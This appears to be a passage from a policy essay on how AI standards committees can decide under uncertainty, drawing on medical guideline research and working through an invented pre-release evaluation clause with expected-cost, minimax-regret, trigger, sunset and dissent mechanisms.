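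Hutchings and Raine recommend mixed groups because such groups take more views into account. In the 2004 experiment, though, the mixed groups agreed with the research less often than the GPs did alone. Including every affected party may therefore make a committee fairer without making it more accurate.

These results support giving a committee a summary of the research only where research exists. The experiment could measure accuracy because studies of the treatments existed. For the invented clause, a summary would help the committee use the cost surveys on delay and perhaps the studies on poor tests. A summary on model theft would contain almost nothing, and the experiment didn't test what groups do with so little evidence. The participants also had nothing to lose from their answers, unlike a company's delegate to a standards committee.

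Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman (2006), in *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, report that formal group methods usually do as well as informal discussion or better. But most of the tests, like many of those on Delphi, took place in settings very different from guideline committees. They found only one study that compared the two approaches on a real guideline, which was about low back pain. Both approaches produced similar statements, though those from the formal method were sometimes more specific.

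### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Under GRADE, panels can seldom justify a strong recommendation, rather than a weak or "conditional" one, when the certainty of the evidence is low or very low.

WHO panels often made strong recommendations even when they had little confidence in the evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers 116 WHO guidelines from 2007 to 2012. In 43 of them, the panels graded both the evidence and the strength of their recommendations, 289 of which were strong. They rated the evidence as low for 95 of these strong recommendations and very low for another 65, together 55%.

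A strong recommendation on weak evidence isn't always a mistake. Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, went through the 160 and sorted them like this:

| Reviewers' judgement | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fits one of GRADE's five exceptions | 25 | 16% |
| The evidence was better than the panel had rated it | 33 | 21% |
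| A statement of good practice | 29 | 18% |
| Should have been conditional | 73 | 46% |

Almost half of the 160 recommendations were stronger than they should have been, and in another fifth the panel had underrated its own evidence. Some of the reviewers were judging the panels by rules they had helped to develop, because they had worked on GRADE. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of eight national guidelines, reports results more favourable to the panels. It found that 64% of the strong recommendations rested on low or very low certainty evidence, but that most of these fitted an exception. None of the guidelines explained this to readers.

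Interviews with WHO panel members suggest why they made strong recommendations on thin evidence. One reason, according to *A number of factors explain why WHO guideline developers make strong recommendations* (2016), was a limited understanding of GRADE. Alexander (2015) also found that members doubted the value of conditional recommendations, understandably, since countries adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often. An AI committee would be similarly tempted to write "shall" on thin evidence, because a company under commercial pressure can easily ignore a "should".

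Another reason for strong advice, according to *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines*, is wide experience of an intervention with no known harm. That may be sensible for folic acid supplements, which WHO recommends making available for women to take by themselves before pregnancy. A clean record is much less reassuring when a danger could stay hidden until the first disaster.

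The method a panel uses seems to matter too. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, examined the guidelines of two American bodies, one for heart disease and one for cancer. Both separated recommendations based on expert consensus from those based on evidence. Among recommendations with low-quality evidence, the share that were strong without fitting any of GRADE's exceptions was:

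| | Consensus | Evidence-based |
|---|---:|---:|
| Heart disease | 56% | 31% |
| Cancer | 25% | 9% |

Panels used consensus mainly where evidence was poorest, not at random, so the two columns may reflect different questions as well as different methods. Still, one would expect experts with less evidence to be more cautious, and these panels were less cautious. For heart disease, 113 of the 115 strong recommendations made by consensus on weak evidence favoured doing something. If AI experts behave the same way, a panel of people who design safety tests may strongly recommend safety tests whatever the evidence.

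Some panel members see the problem themselves. For *The process of developing evidence-based guidance in medicine and public health* (2013), Atkins, Smith and colleagues interviewed 39 members of three groups that advised NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. One member complained that the group had dismissed single trials as not rigorous enough, "yet we were all allowed to pontificate". Others valued the freedom to use their experience, and a chair warned against taking a lack of evidence to mean that a treatment doesn't work.

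Both reactions are reasonable. A drafting committee could respond to both by following GRADE's advice on expert opinion and asking members what evidence their opinions rest on.

### Who has to prove what

Sometimes the evidence can't settle a question, however well a panel handles it. The result then depends on the burden of proof, meaning which side loses if neither can prove its case. The supporters' studies of the invented clause are too indirect to show either that it prevents serious harm or that it does no good, so the clause fails if supporters have the burden of proof and survives if objectors do.

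Drafters can assign the burden of proof without noticing. A consultation that asks for objections to a finished draft tends to make adoption the default, whereas a vote that needs 65% of the population makes rejection the default. Others argue openly about who should bear the burden. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants new kinds of rules "only" once people understand the marginal risks of AI, which puts the burden on regulators. The precautionary principle puts it on whoever wants to do something that might cause grave harm. Anthropic did the same when it required its staff to show that a model was below a dangerous level.

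Precaution can be an argument for or against the clause. Yao and colleagues describe GRADE's five exceptions, and two of them fit this case. A panel may strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence if the patient's life is in danger and the treatment might help. It may also strongly advise against a treatment with uncertain benefits and potentially catastrophic harm. Supporters of the clause would choose the first exception, since a dangerous model might kill people and testing might prevent those deaths, while the two who fear theft would choose the second.

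A better way to place the burden is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Suppose the clause is meant to prevent one danger, which may or may not be real, and the drafters agree on these invented losses. "Regret" is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have.

| | Cost if danger is real | Cost if not | Regret if danger is real | Regret if not |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
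| Reject the clause | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Adopt the clause | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the danger isn't real, the clause causes a loss of 3 in delay and evaluators' time. If the danger is real, the loss is only 2, assuming developers would then have had to do some of that testing anyway.

### Expected cost

One way to decide is to choose the option with the lower average cost, weighted by probability. If p is the probability that the danger is real:

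expected cost of rejecting = 10p

expected cost of adopting = 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p

Adopting has the lower expected loss when 3 − p is less than 10p, or when the probability p is above 3/11 (about 27%). At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 1 for rejecting and 2.9 for adopting. At 50%, it is 5 for rejecting and 2.5 for adopting.

The main objection is that someone has to estimate p. If experts can say only that it lies between 10% and 50%, the rule can give one answer at the low end and the opposite answer at the high end. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers who reject such estimates for the risk from human-level AI because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

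But the drafters still have to judge the probability, even if they refuse to name a number. If they care about average costs and accept the table, rejecting the clause makes sense only if they think the danger's probability is below 27%. As with the ranking of the three objections, they need only a rough judgement of whether the danger is more or less likely than about one in four.

The 27% threshold depends entirely on the losses assigned to each outcome. If missing a real danger counted as a loss of 100 instead of 10, adoption would have the lower expected loss at any probability above about 3%. People who seem to disagree about how likely a disaster is may instead disagree about how bad it would be, or how much weight to give a small company's lost month.

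### Minimax regret

The other rule, minimax regret, needs no probability. It selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 8 for rejecting the clause and 3 for adopting it, so the rule selects adoption.

This is also the main objection to the rule. It would recommend the clause even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a million. It treats a far-fetched disaster exactly like a likely one, so people can change the result by thinking of a worse disaster.

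The two who fear theft could easily do this by adding a third possibility, in which the original danger isn't real but a thief copies a model through an evaluator's account. In that case, adopting the clause leads to a loss of 12 and rejecting it leads to none. The largest regret from adoption rises to 12, above the 8 for rejection, so minimizing the largest regret now means rejecting the clause. They wouldn't need any evidence that theft was likely. The result would be the same if theft had a 1% chance, which would add only about 0.1 to the expected loss from adopting the clause.

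A lobbyist could also change the result by adding an option that nobody would choose. Suppose the new option is to reject the clause and also scrap an existing safety check, which together would cost 12 if the danger is real and save 6 if it isn't. Adopting the clause or only rejecting it now carries more regret if there is no danger, because either choice misses that saving. The largest regrets become 8 for rejecting the clause, 9 for adopting it and 10 for scrapping the check. Rejection now wins because its largest regret is the smallest, even though the new option ranks last and the clause's own costs haven't changed.

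Drafters can still use the two rules together. With the costs in the first table, both rules favour the clause above 27%. Below 27% they conflict, and the drafters have to make an open value judgement about how much to give up to guard against an unlikely danger.

### Conditional rules

Drafters who can't settle a question now can write a rule that takes effect only after a specified finding. In the United States, for example, some extra weeks of unemployment benefits start automatically when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. Bommasani and colleagues recommend such if-then rules for AI because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. A developer who thinks the danger isn't real should have little to lose by accepting a duty that applies only if it turns out to be real.

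The invented clause might require 30 days' access only "once a model gives novices substantial help in making a biological weapon". The drafters would need a measurable finding, someone trusted to measure it and a response ready to use. But the dispute would then be about the threshold. Small developers might argue that "substantial" means doubling a novice's chance of success, while campaigners might want the duty to start at a tenth of that increase. They would also argue about which test to use and who should run it. Anthropic and METR had a similar disagreement about whether AI had sped up Anthropic's research enough to count.

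Having that argument early, before anyone knows which company will reach the threshold first, can still be worthwhile. The forecasters who argued about catastrophe for eight weeks found few questions whose answers would change many minds, but a trigger can work without changing minds as long as it binds the people who accepted it beforehand.

Another problem with this version of the clause is that evaluators may need access to the model to find out whether it has reached the threshold. Drafters could instead use something easier to observe, such as the computing power used for training. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but Casper and colleagues defend using it for process rules, where a wrongly included company usually suffers little. Using it to trigger a ban would be much harder to defend.

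### Duties to collect data

A rule can also produce the evidence its drafters lacked. The clause could require evaluators to report how many of the 30 days they used and what they found that the company's own tests had missed. Developers could report any attempts to break into evaluators' accounts and what they lost by waiting.

Without such a duty, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about internal documents, because an engineer's email about a possible fault can help the other side in court. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can also choose to publish only what makes it look good.

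In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared the rules of Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US with their list. By their count, only Brazil and the EU required incident reporting, and none of the seven fully required independent risk assessments. California's later Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects whistleblowers.

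Opponents worry that the data will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if it persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That is a fair answer to companies that ask for more evidence, though officials can also misread data or use it selectively.

Data collection works much better for common events than for rare ones. After 50 evaluations, drafters would know quite a lot about delay. If none of the 50 had led to a theft, the chance of theft could still be as high as 6% per evaluation, because at that rate 50 independent evaluations would have about a 5% chance of producing no theft (0.94^50 ≈ 0.05). Drafters would need about 300 evaluations without a theft to rule out a 1% chance with the same confidence. They would learn more, and sooner, from failed break-ins, so the reports should include them.

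### Expiry dates

An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a set day unless someone renews it. Legislatures have used sunset clauses for measures they weren't sure about or wanted only temporarily. Most of the emergency powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 were set to expire after two years. The United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it.

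An expiry date reverses the burden of proof, because objectors have to live with the rule only until that date, when its supporters have to win again to keep it. This might persuade small developers to accept the hypothetical clause for two years. It also gives opponents a reason to wait and to produce as little evidence as possible, so an expiry date works best with a duty to collect data. Without new data, the drafters will have the same argument again two years later.

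Raine, Sanderson and Black, in *Developing clinical guidelines*, propose a milder version for medicine. Researchers would repeat the search for evidence every two years, and the original group would decide whether to reconsider its guideline. The group would meet earlier if an important study came out. A rule would stay in force until someone changed it, which is safer if the danger is real but makes a useless rule harder to remove. Two years is a long time in AI, so early meetings would probably matter more than the regular review.

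### Published minority opinions

The easiest remedy is to publish the losing side's reasons. Judges in many countries do this when they disagree with a ruling, and members of the US Federal Trade Commission publish dissents from its decisions. Raine and colleagues want guideline groups to report how closely their members agreed and why they disagreed, for example because they read the research differently or had different views on cost. Most groups publish only the recommendation, so readers can't tell a narrow decision from a unanimous one.

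For the invented clause, the two people who fear theft could write a page describing how a thief might get in and what evidence would show they were wrong. The committee could still adopt the clause. If someone later tried that route, the next committee could read the warning instead of searching old minutes to find out whether anyone had thought of it.

A published dissent gives a company that dislikes the text something to quote in court or to legislators, so the majority may press dissenters to keep quiet. Delegates may also fear losing their jobs if they disagree with their employer. A committee can protect dissenters by publishing their arguments without names, but readers then can't check whether a dissenter had a financial interest. If a dissent warns about theft, the committee may also have to leave out details that would help a thief.
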